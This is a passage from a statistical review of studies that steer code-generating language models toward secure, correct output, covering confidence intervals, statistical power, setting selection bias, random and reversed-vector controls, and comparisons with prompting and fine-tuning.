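| Path traversal (CWE-022) | −5.9 [−13.7, +2.8], p = 0.92 | +6.4 [−7.8, +20.1], p = 0.19 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-079) | +38.4 [+24.5, +52.2], p < 0.0001 | +20.1 [+2.7, +36.8], p = 0.014 |
| Code injection (CWE-094) | +4.7 [−3.3, +12.0], p = 0.12 | +13.8 [−2.5, +30.8], p = 0.052 |
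| Faulty certificate checks (CWE-295) | +17.2 [−1.9, +37.1], p = 0.04 | +4.7 [−14.2, +23.1], p = 0.32 |
| Unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) | +73.3 [+62.1, +83.0], p < 0.0001 | +14.0 [−2.7, +30.5], p = 0.050 |

On Llama, the results for cross-site scripting and deserialization are decisive. For deserialization, CodeQL flagged 33 programs without steering and none with it, a difference that would be significant under any reasonable statistical test.

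The result for certificate checks is much less certain. Yan and Yao count it as a third significant gain because p is 0.04, but the interval includes zero. The two figures are compatible because the p-value is one-sided, meaning it is the probability of a gain at least this large if steering had no effect. Counting equally large losses too would roughly double it, to 0.08. A one-sided test is a poor fit here because it matters whether steering does harm. Testing path traversal for harm instead would give a p-value of about 0.08, though the reported 0.92 looks like a plain null result.

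Yan and Yao also describe the code injection result on Llama as borderline at the 5% level. The p-value they cite, 0.052, is for the fall in the vulnerability rate V. The p-value for the joint score is 0.12.

The table has ten tests. If steering had no effect anywhere, ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 40% of the time. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to 0.005, and only the two decisive Llama results remain significant at that level.

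The results vary widely across the five weaknesses, which the averages in the paper's abstract don't show. On Llama, V fell by 51.0 points for cross-site scripting and 64.7 for deserialization, which together make up 89% of the total fall. V fell by an average of about 5 points for the other three. Deserialization also accounts for 94% of the total gain in correctness, and without it the average gain would be about half a point instead of 7.5.

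The abstract gives the average fall in V as 26.9 points, but the five published changes average 26.1. The higher figure results from counting the 1.9-point rise for certificate checks as a fall.

### Pairing and the bootstrap

Pairing steered and unsteered results makes the comparison more precise, because tasks that give the same result either way add no noise to the difference. If each task scores +1 when steering fixes it, −1 when steering breaks it and 0 otherwise, then:

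standard error of the gain = √((d − g²) ÷ n)

Here d is the share of tasks whose result changed, g is the net gain and n is the number of tasks. The standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance, and a 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. With 51 tasks, 20% of results changing and a net gain of 5 points, the standard error is 6.2 points. Comparing two separate sets of 51 tasks with pass rates near 50% would give a standard error of 9.9 points, and that design would need about 2.5 times as many tasks to match the paired design's standard error.

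A paired test needs the result for every task, because the totals alone don't determine how strong the evidence is. CodeQL flagged code injection in 26 of Llama's programs without steering and in 19 with it. If seven programs lost their flag and none gained one, the exact paired test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.016. If twelve lost a flag and five gained one, the totals are the same but the p-value is 0.14.

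The joint score is a product of two rates, so the simple formula doesn't apply to it. Yan and Yao use a paired bootstrap, which imitates drawing new sets of questions. In its usual form, it works like this for 51 questions:

1. Draw 51 questions at random from the 51, putting each one back after drawing it. Some questions come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. For the drawn questions, take the labels of both the steered and the unsteered program, so that the pairs stay together.
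3. Calculate C(1 − V) for each condition and subtract.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times.

The middle 95% of the 10,000 differences gives an interval, and the share of differences at or below zero gives a one-sided p-value.

The bootstrap resamples only the observed results, so it works poorly when a rate is near 0% or 100%. CodeQL flagged none of the 51 steered deserialization programs, so every resample also has a vulnerability rate of 0% and the bootstrap interval has zero width. The Wilson interval, which Yan and Yao also use, handles this case better. It runs from 0% to 7% for the steered programs and from 51% to 76% for the unsteered ones, of which CodeQL flagged 33 of 51. The gap between these intervals is strong evidence that V fell, although the true rate with steering may not be zero.

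The paper labels the intervals for the joint score "Wilson" too, but the Wilson method is for a single proportion and doesn't directly give an interval for a change in a product. These may be mislabeled bootstrap intervals.

### How many tasks a small gain needs

Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a two-sided threshold of 0.05. For a paired comparison, the number of tasks is roughly:

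n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × d ÷ g²

The 1.96 comes from the threshold and the 0.84 from the desired power. Suppose steering changes the result on 20% of tasks and the net gain is 5 points, so that it fixes 12.5% of tasks and breaks 7.5%. The formula gives 627 tasks, and a slightly more exact version gives about 625. The more exact version also gives these figures:

| Share of results that change | Net gain of 2 points | Net gain of 5 points | Net gain of 10 points |
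|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,960 tasks | 310 tasks | 76 tasks |
| 20% | 3,920 tasks | 625 tasks | 155 tasks |
| 40% | 7,850 tasks | 1,250 tasks | 310 tasks |

Detecting a gain half as large requires four times as many tasks. A vector that changes many programs without much net benefit also needs a larger test than one that changes few, because the extra fixes and breaks are mostly noise. Researchers can estimate d from a small pilot before they decide how many tasks to run.

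If 20% of results change on a set of 51 tasks, the exact paired test uses only about ten tasks. At least nine of those ten must change from fail to pass for the improvement to be significant at the 0.05 level. An experiment of this size would detect a true gain of 5 points about one time in eight at best. Any gain it detected would be an overestimate, because a measured gain must be at least 12 points to be significant, which is more than twice the true gain.

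A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that steering does nothing. The interval for certificate checks on Qwen runs from a loss of 14 points to a gain of 23, so the method could be a serious failure or very useful. Tahimic and Cheng's experiment was more sensitive, because it had about 388 tasks and only 28 results changed. Even so, it had 80% power only for net changes of about 4 points or more, and they measured a loss of 1.5 points.

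### What repeated runs measure

Generating several programs per task helps with one source of error, the randomness of sampling. It doesn't help with the choice of tasks. For the average pass rate in one condition:

variance of the score = B ÷ n + W ÷ (n × k)

B is how much the true pass rate varies between tasks, W is the average variance from sampling within a task, and k is the number of programs per task. As k grows, the W term shrinks toward zero, while the B term stays the same.

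If a model always solves about half of a benchmark's 91 prompts and never solves the rest, ten runs would give ten identical scores, and a confidence interval based on those runs would have zero width. But another 91 prompts of the same kind could easily give a score anywhere from 40% to 60%.

Wendlinger and colleagues report SCS-Code intervals of ±0.3 to ±1.8 points, based on ten such runs. These intervals are appropriate for describing how the model does on exactly these prompts. A claim about secure coding in general is less certain, because the choice of prompts adds a standard error of up to 5.2 points to each condition's score (0.5 ÷ √91).

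The error in the gain should be smaller, because the steered and unsteered models share the same prompts and much of the variation in difficulty cancels. The size of the reduction depends on how much the effect of steering varies across prompts. If we assume that the true change has a standard deviation of 30 points across prompts, the standard error of the average gain would be 3.1 points. DeepSeek-Coder's gain of 7.5 points in the joint rate would then be significant, and Llama 3.1's gain of 3.2 would not. Calculating the actual standard error requires the joint rate for each prompt with and without steering.

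DuoSteer's main results have the opposite weakness. Those intervals cover the choice of questions, but the model runs at temperature 0 and writes one program per question. To check whether the gains depend on this, Yan and Yao repeated the Llama experiment at a temperature of 0.7 with the same steering settings. The joint score rose for all five weaknesses, but the sizes of the changes were quite different:

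| Weakness | Change at temperature 0 | Change at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | −5.9 | +3.8 (p = 0.31) |
| Cross-site scripting | +38.4 | +47.9 (p < 0.0001) |
| Code injection | +4.7 | +8.0 (p = 0.052) |
| Faulty certificate checks | +17.2 | +22.2 (p = 0.006) |
| Unsafe deserialization | +73.3 | +29.9 (p < 0.0001) |

The gain for deserialization is still far beyond chance, but less than half its original size. The new value is well outside the original interval of +62.1 to +83.0 because that interval doesn't account for a change in how the software picks tokens. The joint score with steering fell from 94.1 to 39.6. A developer who samples at an ordinary temperature shouldn't expect the headline result.

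The rerun makes the gain for certificate checks more believable, because the programs were new and p fell to 0.006. But the questions were the same, so this isn't an independent replication.

### Tasks that resemble each other

The formulas above treat every task as a separate piece of evidence. Benchmarks often contain groups of related tasks, such as several questions about the same kind of file upload, and steering will tend to fix or break such a group together. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating standard errors over groups in such cases. If groups have m members and the correlation within a group is ρ, then:

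effective number of tasks = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Programs written for the same prompt also form a group, since their results may be correlated. Lu and colleagues scored 6,000 programs per condition, but from only 200 prompts. If the correlation within a prompt were 0.5, those 6,000 programs would carry about as much information as 390 programs from separate prompts. The confidence interval for a rate near 50% would then be ±5.0 percentage points, compared with ±1.3 if the programs were treated as independent.

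Prompts can also form groups, and measurements by Lu and colleagues suggest that for cryptographic code the groups that matter are types of misuse. When they compared the activation differences for the same misuse in different languages, the average cosine similarity was between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the model. For different misuses in the same language it was only about 0.1. Steering is therefore likely to affect a Java and a Python task about weak hash functions in similar ways. If 200 prompts cover ten types of misuse, the effective sample size for predicting the effect on a new type is closer to ten than to 200.

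The corresponding sample size for DuoSteer is five weaknesses. The average change in Llama's joint score across them is 25.5 points, and if they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from −13 to +64. But Yan and Yao picked weaknesses that had validated CodeQL queries, so even this wide interval understates the uncertainty. The evidence that DuoSteer reduces CodeQL's alerts for deserialization is strong, but it is of very little use for predicting the effect on a weakness outside these five.

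Some questions within each set of 51 may also be related. If a benchmark's makers wrote five tasks and had a language model turn each into about ten variants, a correlation of 0.5 between results on variants of the same task would reduce the 51 questions to an effective sample size of about nine. The bootstrap can account for this by resampling whole groups of variants instead of single questions. With only five groups, though, no method would give a precise interval.

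### Picking the best setting on the test questions

For each weakness, Yan and Yao report the settings that gave the highest joint score on the test questions. They disclose this and describe the results as the method's capacity, not as what a user should expect. In their single-vector experiments, they tried up to 20 combinations, from four choices for the number of attention heads and five strengths. DuoSteer has two vectors, each with its own heads and strength, so a full grid would contain 400 combinations. They don't say how much of it they searched.

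The best of 20 settings will usually look good even if none has any effect on average. Suppose there are 51 tasks and each setting changes 20% of the results, with fixes and breaks equally likely. The net change for one setting then has a standard deviation of √(0.20 ÷ 51), or 6.3 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best setting would show a gain of about 12 points on average.

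| Independent settings tried | Expected best result, 51 tasks | Expected best result, 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 5 | +7 points | +2 points |
| 20 | +12 points | +4 points |
| 100 | +16 points | +5 points |

In practice, results from different settings are correlated. Strengths of 2 and 3 applied to the same heads will fix and break many of the same programs, so picking the better of the two inflates the measured gain less than picking the better of two unrelated vectors. If the results of all 20 settings had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the expected false gain would be about 8 points instead of 12. The bias may be even smaller when the settings are very similar.

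The confidence intervals don't include this error. The bootstrap described above resamples the questions for a setting that the researchers have already picked, so it doesn't account for how they picked it. The five positive changes on Qwen are also weaker evidence than they seem, because picking the best setting for each weakness tends to produce positive changes even if steering has no real effect.

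Selecting the best steering setting also biases comparisons with other methods in favor of steering. Yan and Yao report one setting each for fine-tuning and for a prompt that lists security pitfalls, but the best of many settings for the steering methods. A fairer comparison would try the same number of settings for every method, or choose all settings on separate data.

### What happened with held-out settings

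Yan and Yao provide a useful check on their own results. For each weakness on Llama, they chose the settings again using 100 pairs of programs from outside the test set, and then ran the test with those settings. The changes in the joint score were:

| Weakness | Settings chosen on the test questions | Settings chosen on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | −5.9 | −6.9 |
| Cross-site scripting | +38.4 | +35.2 |
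| Code injection | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Faulty certificate checks | +17.2 | +11.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | +73.3 | +73.3 |

The average gain fell only from 25.5 to 22.7 points, but most of the drop came where the evidence was already weak. The gain for code injection nearly disappeared, and the gain for certificate checks shrank by more than a third. If the interval for certificate checks is still about as wide as before, the 11.0-point gain has a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.13.

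For deserialization, both procedures picked the same settings. For cross-site scripting, one picked a strength of 3 for safety and 2 for correctness, and the other picked 2 for safety and 3 for correctness, but the results were almost the same. This is good evidence that the gain did not come from lucky selection, because such a gain would probably vanish at neighbouring strengths.

Using held-out settings also narrows DuoSteer's lead over the security prompt. For cross-site scripting, the prompt reached a joint score of 72.8. DuoSteer scored 79.1 with settings chosen on the test questions and 75.9 with held-out settings, so its lead fell from 6.3 points to 3.1. One program in this test is worth about 2 points.

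Yan and Yao say the 100 pairs came from the fifth of the data they set aside when training probes. But for three weaknesses, a fifth of the roughly 400 pairs is only about 80, so some of the 100 must have come from elsewhere. This doesn't affect the test questions, which come from a different benchmark. The paper has no such check for Qwen, so we don't know how much of the gains on that model depends on selection.

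### Task vectors: 17 scenarios and one fixed strength

Similar questions arise when researchers edit a model's weights instead of its activations. Wang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, fine-tuned a model once to prefer secure programs and once to prefer vulnerable ones. Subtracting the original weights from each result gives two "task vectors". Their method, SecVecCoder, combines them:

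new weights = original weights + secure vector − θ × insecure vector

θ is the strength. The main test consists of 17 scenarios from CodeGuard+, covering nine CWEs, with 100 programs per scenario. The outcome is the joint rate, based on unit tests and CodeQL. One scenario is worth 5.9 points, however many programs the model writes for it.

Wang and colleagues first compared three ways of combining the vectors at seven strengths on six models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters. With the best combination and strength for each model, the joint rate rose by an average of 36.1% relative to the original model. With the formula above and θ fixed at 1.5 for every model, the average gain was 28.3%, so more than a fifth of the 36.1% gain came from tuning each model separately. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the relative gain was at least 22.9% with the best setting and 3.2% with the fixed one.

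Choosing the best setting for each model also increases the measured improvement over the model fine-tuned on secure code alone. Wang and colleagues report that task-vector arithmetic improved on that baseline by 23.6% on average with each model's best setting. With θ fixed at 1.5, the average improvement calculated from the published rates is about 16%.

The researchers also chose the fixed strength using the test set, picking 1.5 because it gave the highest average on the 17 test scenarios. They had six validation scenarios, but used those to choose the fine-tuning settings. Choosing one value for all six models leaves much less room for luck than choosing a separate value for each, so the remaining bias is probably small.

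A second test avoids it. It has 12 scenarios from four CWEs that were absent from the training data, and these scenarios played no part in choosing θ. The joint rates without and with the task vectors, all at 1.5, were:

| Model | 17 main scenarios | 12 scenarios with new CWEs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 66.5% → 90.4% | 73.3% → 91.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 60.0% → 96.0% | 36.7% → 75.8% |
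| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 57.6% → 73.4% | 57.5% → 82.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 66.1% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 68.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 61.2% → 74.8% | 44.2% → 56.7% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 58.2% → 70.6% | 46.7% → 48.7% |

The average gain was 17.3 points on the main scenarios and 19.0 on the new ones. If choosing θ on the main scenarios had inflated the result much, the gain on the new ones would probably have been smaller. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence that the method works beyond the scenarios used to tune it.

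With only 12 scenarios, the test is still very small. The edited Qwen2.5-Coder-3B passed the unit tests every time, and its joint rate of 91.7% matches 11/12. That would fit eleven scenarios in which every program was secure and one in which every program was insecure. If so, the researchers learned hardly more from 100 programs per scenario than they would have from one. All six models were also tested on the same 12 scenarios, so their gains aren't independent confirmations.

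The comparison with other security methods is weaker evidence than the comparison with the original models. Wang and colleagues ran the competing methods with their developers' recommended settings but chose SecVecCoder's steering strength on the main scenarios. SecVecCoder came first on five of six models in those scenarios, but on StarCoder2-7B it led SafeCoder by only 2.6 points, equivalent to less than half a scenario. On the four new CWEs, SecVecCoder came first on three models. SafeCoder led on the other three, possibly because its training data covered three of the four CWEs.

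### Setting the strength on other data

The simplest way to avoid selection bias is to fix the strength before the test. Wendlinger and colleagues did this in their main results, using α = 1 for every model and a layer chosen on the two-option questions. They may have missed a better strength, but because they didn't search over strengths, their gains aren't inflated by picking the best one.

If a search is necessary, it needs enough data to tell the settings apart. Tahimic and Cheng set aside a tenth of MBPP, about 97 problems, for choosing the strength. Gemma-2-2b would fail about 68 of those. If steering fixed 4% of those failures, as it did in the main analysis, they chose a strength of 29 based on about three programs. Choosing the strength on separate data avoids biasing the final test, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen strength is a good one.

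Researchers with only 51 tasks can use cross-validation. They split the tasks into five groups, choose the strength using four groups and score the fifth at that strength, then repeat this until they have scored all five. Each task is therefore scored at a strength chosen without it. The chosen strength may differ between rounds, so the result measures the whole procedure, including the search, rather than one particular strength.

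Researchers can also correct for a search after the fact. For each task, they record the change (+1, 0 or −1) under every setting. They then choose about half the tasks at random, reverse the signs of those tasks' changes under all settings, and note the best setting's average gain. Repeating this thousands of times shows roughly how large the best gain would be if steering made no difference on average. Reversing each task's signs under all settings together preserves the correlations between settings, so the method doesn't overcorrect when 20 settings behave like three or four. The calculation needs no new programs if the researchers kept the result for every task at every strength.

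## Controls: is it the concept or any disturbance

A steering experiment can find a gain in code quality that has nothing to do with the concept the vector is supposed to represent, because an arbitrary disturbance can also help by luck. This can happen even with enough tasks, a fairly chosen strength and a reliable measure. Researchers can test the link to the concept by steering in an irrelevant direction, or by deleting the concept's direction from the model or reversing it. They can also check whether a simpler method gives the same gain.

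### Random vectors of the same size

To make a random control, a researcher draws every entry of a vector from a normal distribution and rescales the result to the length of the steering vector v:

control = random vector × (length of v ÷ length of random vector)

The control is a random vector with the same norm as v and nearly orthogonal to it. In d dimensions, the cosine similarity between v and a random vector is typically about 1/√d in magnitude, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B.

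Wendlinger and colleagues ran this control for SCS-Code with five random vectors on Llama 3.1. The last column is again the pass rate minus the joint rate.

| | Pass rate | Secure among passing | Joint rate | Works but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 75.9% | 61.5% | 49.7% | 26.2% |
| Random vectors, average | 75.6% | 60.9% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| Security vector | 78.8% | 61.9% | 52.9% | 25.9% |

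The random vectors changed very little, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the rise in the joint rate. But there were only five of them, and a security vector no different from a random one would still come first out of six about 17% of the time. Lowering that chance to 5% would take 19 random vectors.

It is less clear that the gain comes from security. As in the comparison with no steering, the vector mostly made more programs work. Its pass rate was 3.2 points higher than that of the random vectors, but the share of programs that worked and were insecure differed by only 0.7 points.

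Comparing v with a random vector can't rule out that v represents some other useful concept. Steering with a vector for functional correctness would test this better. Wendlinger and colleagues built such a vector by putting subtle bugs into correct programs, but they only compared its direction with the security vector's. The cosine similarity was 0.02 on Llama 3.1 and 0.44 on DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder also had the largest gain in the joint rate, and its pass rate rose. Some of that gain may therefore come from correctness, and steering DeepSeek-Coder with the correctness vector would show how much.

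The vector may also reflect quirks of the example pairs. In the Java pairs, the secure and insecure programs differed in length by 159 characters on average, which Wendlinger and colleagues suspect adds noise to the Java vector. They steered with the Python vector and checked it against two others built from different collections of Python code. At layer 15, the cosine similarities among the three were between 0.58 and 0.75 on Llama 3.1 and above 0.9 on StarCoder2. A quirk of one collection is unlikely to produce that much agreement, but a quirk common to all three, such as longer secure programs, could. A vector built from equally secure programs of different lengths would be a good control for length.

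### Random controls without figures

Yan and Yao tried a random direction and a random choice of attention heads as controls for DuoSteer. They write that, as they expected, neither lowered the vulnerability rate V, but they give no figures.

Part of their reasoning is that randomly chosen heads almost never include any of the few heads that matter. That doesn't hold if the heads that matter are the ones they steer. Llama has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 32 share at least one head 64% of the time, and two random sets of 64 share four on average. Four heads out of 64 may well be too few to have much effect, so the conclusion could still be right, but it needs measurements to support it.

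The figures would also show how many programs an intervention of that size breaks, which is a real risk at these strengths. When Yan and Yao tried a single vector for safety and correctness combined, strengths above 3 made the model produce empty strings, repeated tokens or text that wasn't code. DuoSteer uses strengths of up to 5, although its high correctness scores on cross-site scripting and deserialization rule out a collapse in those two categories.

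The combined vector is a useful control. It contrasts safe, correct programs with vulnerable, incorrect ones, and Yan and Yao added it to heads that they had also chosen by causal effect. With the vector at its best setting, CodeQL still flagged 49.0% of the programs for cross-site scripting and 49.0% for deserialization, compared with 3.9% and 0% under DuoSteer. Adding a vector made from labelled code to influential heads is therefore not enough to produce DuoSteer's two large gains, which clearly depend on the choice of vectors and the heads that receive them.

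### An irrelevant feature at strengths 29 and 287

As a control, Tahimic and Cheng used an SAE feature that doesn't distinguish correct from incorrect code. They compared it with the "correct" feature at a strength of 29 and with a separate "incorrect" feature at 287.

The comparison at strength 287 is uninformative. The "incorrect" feature was meant to break the program while preserving its structure, but in the published example it replaced the body of a working function with repeated 8s. The control feature also ruined the output. When an intervention is strong enough to destroy any program, its direction no longer matters, so researchers need to compare directions at a strength where the control leaves most programs intact.

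At 29, the comparison could be informative, but Tahimic and Cheng don't state in the text how many solutions the control fixed or broke. Without those counts, the 11 fixes from the "correct" feature are hard to interpret. Their one-tailed binomial test also treats the control's rate as exactly known. Suppose the control fixed 3 of the 272 failing solutions. The binomial test would give a p-value of about 0.0003 for 11 fixes, but the control's count could easily have been 1 or 6. If no solution was fixed in both conditions, a paired comparison of 11 with 3 gives a one-tailed p-value of 0.03.

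The control feature also comes from layer 1, while the "correct" feature comes from layer 16. The same strength can disturb one layer much more than another, depending on how large the activations are. A control from layer 16 would avoid this problem.

### Deleting the feature

Tahimic and Cheng also deleted features from the model. They changed every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it could no longer write anything along the feature's direction. If d is that direction, scaled to length one, and y is what a layer would normally add, then:

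new output = y − (y · d) × d

Deleting the "correct" feature broke 97 of the 116 passing solutions (83.6%), while deleting the irrelevant feature broke 22 (19.0%). The gap is far too large to be chance, and Tahimic and Cheng conclude that the model needs the "correct" feature to generate code.

Harm from deleting a feature doesn't imply that adding more of it improves code. Deletion compares the normal amount of the feature with none, while steering compares the normal amount with more. In the same study, deleting the feature was disastrous, but adding more of it also broke 17 solutions and fixed only 11.

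The result also doesn't show that the feature represents correctness. After the deletion, the model wrote comments or empty strings where it had written working functions. The comments were relevant to the task, so the model still seemed able to interpret it. Adding the feature makes spaces, tabs and comment markers more probable. These effects would fit a feature that helps the model start writing code of any quality. The 272 solutions that failed even without the deletion could test this. If deletion turns those into comments too, writing code depends on the feature even when the code is incorrect.

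The irrelevant feature may be too weak a control. Deleting a direction removes only the model's activation along it, so deleting one the model hardly uses does little harm. A feature that is never active on these prompts would also show no difference between correct and incorrect code. A fairer control would be a feature that is active about as often and as strongly as the "correct" one.

Even so, deleting the irrelevant feature gives an idea of how much an arbitrary change can do:

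| | Solutions fixed | Solutions broken | Passing afterwards, of 388 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with the "correct" feature | 11 | 17 | 110 |
| Deleting the irrelevant feature | 15 | 22 | 109 |

Deletion and steering are different interventions, so this isn't a matched comparison. But they gave nearly the same results, so it's hard to attribute the 11 fixes to a concept of correctness.

### Steering backwards

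Wendlinger and colleagues also ran SCS-Code backwards on all six models, which should make the code less secure if the vector represents security. With a reversed, an unsteered and a forward score for each model, it is possible to separate the part of the gain that depends on the vector's sign from the part that doesn't:

sign-dependent part = (forward − reversed) ÷ 2

sign-independent part = (forward + reversed) ÷ 2 − unsteered

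The two parts add up to the gain from forward steering. The joint rates are in percent and the parts in percentage points:

| Model | Reversed | Unsteered | Forward | Sign-dependent | Sign-independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 31.6 | 33.0 | 34.9 | 1.65 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 1.15 | 2.05 |
| Mistral | 37.1 | 44.2 | 48.7 | 5.80 | −1.30 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 47.3 | 52.8 | 60.3 | 6.50 | 1.00 |
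| CodeLlama | 42.9 | 42.1 | 48.2 | 2.65 | 3.45 |
| StarCoder2 | 42.2 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 2.10 | −1.20 |

The joint rate fell under reversed steering in four of the six models and rose slightly in Llama 3.1 and CodeLlama. Averaged over the six, the sign-dependent part of the gain is 3.3 points and the sign-independent part is 0.7, so most of the gain depends on the vector's direction.

On Mistral, DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2, reversed steering left the pass rate about the same or raised it, while the share of programs that worked but were insecure rose by 5.8 to 6.9 points. A general disturbance would probably lower the pass rate, so this is the best evidence from SCS-Code that the vector carries information about security.

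The two small increases, 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 and 0.8 for CodeLlama, could easily be noise. The published intervals imply margins of error of about 1.1 and 1.5 points for these differences, not counting error from the choice of prompts. Llama's unsteered joint rate also differed by 0.4 points between two sets of runs.

Another possible explanation is that the effect is one-sided. If a model already writes the insecure version wherever it is likely to, subtracting the vector will change little. When forward steering helps and reversed steering does nothing, the formulas split the gain equally between the two parts, and CodeLlama's results roughly fit this pattern. But reversed steering lowered CodeLlama's security rate, which also counts programs that fail their tests, from 69.2% to 61.3%, so its code did have room to get worse.

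Stronger steering gives a clearer result for Llama 3.1. The joint rate fell from 49.3% without steering to 47.6% at a strength of −2, 45.5% at −3 and 48.4% at +3, all in the same runs. The change at +3 combines a sign-dependent gain of 1.4 points with a sign-independent loss of 2.4 points. The vector still pushed the code in the intended direction, but the disturbance lowered the joint rate by more than this push raised it.

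Yan and Yao report no reversed runs for DuoSteer. In their ethics statement, they recommend against negating the safety vector because doing so could make a model write more vulnerable code. That is sensible for deployment, but a reversed run on a benchmark would test whether the vector represents safety, and the researchers wouldn't have to release the resulting programs.

### Asking for secure code, or training for it

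Comparing steering with prompting or fine-tuning shows whether the gain requires the vector, but not what the vector represents. The table gives the joint score C(1 − V) on Llama for the two alternatives that Yan and Yao tested, fine-tuning and hint prompting (putting the list of pitfalls in the prompt).

| Weakness | Unsteered | Hint prompting | Fine-tuning | DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9 | 40.4 | 39.3 | 43.0 |
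| Cross-site scripting | 40.7 | 72.8 | 21.3 | 79.1 |
| Code injection | 12.5 | 10.2 | 1.1 | 17.2 |
| Faulty certificate checks | 38.8 | 30.0 | 41.0 | 56.0 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 20.8 | 13.8 | 34.5 | 94.1 |
| Average | 32.3 | 33.4 | 27.4 | 57.9 |

DuoSteer beat both alternatives on all five weaknesses. It still beat hint prompting on all five when its settings came from held-out data, though by only 1.6 points on path traversal. Hints lowered the joint score on four weaknesses (four in the paper's table, but three in the paper's text), mostly because fewer programs worked.

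However, Yan and Yao report the best of many settings only for steering, so the alternatives might have done better with other settings. The fine-tuning result for code injection is suspiciously poor. They trained the model on 5,000 of its own safe, correct programs, and afterwards GPT-4.1 accepted only one of its 51 programs, down from 13. A different learning rate or amount of training might have worked much better.

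They also measured how the hints changed the model's activations. For each weakness, they took the prompts where the hint had turned a flagged program into an unflagged one and looked at the attention head with the largest causal effect on safety. The hints shifted that head's output noticeably, but almost exactly at right angles to the safety vector, with a cosine similarity within 0.02 of zero. Yan and Yao infer that prompting and steering complement each other. The result also raises doubt about whether the vector is the model's general representation of writing safe code, because a successful request for safe code should then move the activations along it. The measurement covers only one head per weakness, so a shift along the vector may show up elsewhere.

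Adding hints to DuoSteer raised the joint score from 43.0 to 47.4 on path traversal and from 17.2 to 18.9 on code injection, but lowered it from 94.1 to 52.6 on deserialization. Yan and Yao didn't readjust the steering strengths for the longer prompts, which may explain the drop.

Wendlinger and colleagues compared SCS-Code with other methods on CWEval. The joint rates were:

| Model | Unsteered | Security comment | Other method | Steering |
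|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 13.6% | 13.0% | 15.9% (constrained decoding) | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 16.8% | 17.0% | 19.2% (constrained decoding) | 20.1% |
| CodeLlama | 19.0% | 13.1% | 4.6% (SafeCoder) | 20.1% |
| Mistral | 17.0% | 11.8% | 12.1% (SafeCoder) | 18.9% |

Steering came first on all four models, but it led constrained decoding by only 0.9 points on each of the two models tested with both methods. The comment is also a weak form of prompting, because the models were completing code rather than answering a request. A model trained to follow instructions might respond better to a direct request for secure code.

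### AxBench and a reply

Researchers also disagree about whether steering can beat prompting on ordinary text. The AxBench benchmark (Wu et al., 2025) tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept into its answers. Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked much better than the alternatives, and that SAE features did worse than even simple baselines.

In AxBench, a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

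score = 3 ÷ (1/fluency + 1/instruction + 1/concept)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the score zero. A method therefore can't score well by forcing the concept into text that no longer makes sense.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result underestimates SAE steering because the features were poorly labelled. They labelled features of Gemma-2-9b by matching each feature's activity to the tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the 50 best matches and chose a strength for each feature by cross-validation, whereas AxBench used one strength for all features. With these changes, SAE steering came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, but still scored below prompting.

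The reply shows that a well-chosen SAE feature can steer a model effectively. But Jørgensen and Hansen could pick topics for which the SAE had a good feature, such as a sport with its own tag. A researcher who wants correct code has to use whatever feature comes closest to correctness, and the best one Tahimic and Cheng found only weakly separated correct from incorrect cases.

Neither AxBench nor the reply measures code quality, so they don't settle whether prompting would improve it more than steering would. A model can easily mention baseball when asked, but it may be unable to write a correct program however clear the prompt is. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

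### Side effects on other behaviour

A vector that represents only secure code should not change answers to unrelated questions. Wendlinger and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for advice on planning an event in the user's home town. With the security vector at three times the usual strength, the answer recommended a location that was safe and complied with local regulations. With the vector reversed, the printed part of the answer mentioned neither safety nor regulations. They found the effect less pronounced at lower strengths. The vector may represent a broader idea of safety, although a single pair of answers can't establish that.

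Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) studied side effects more systematically in *SteeringControl*, though not on code. They used five steering methods on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to change how the models handled harmful requests, social bias and made-up facts. They then measured ten behaviours they hadn't steered, including flattery, expert-level reasoning, moral judgement and political views. How well steering worked depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and a poor combination could severely change the other behaviours.

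They measure success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved:

effectiveness = (steered score − unsteered score) ÷ (1 − unsteered score)

A rise from 40% to 55% gives 0.25, because it covers 15 of the 60 points between 40% and 100%. Changes in the other behaviours are reported separately, so a large effect on the target can't hide them.

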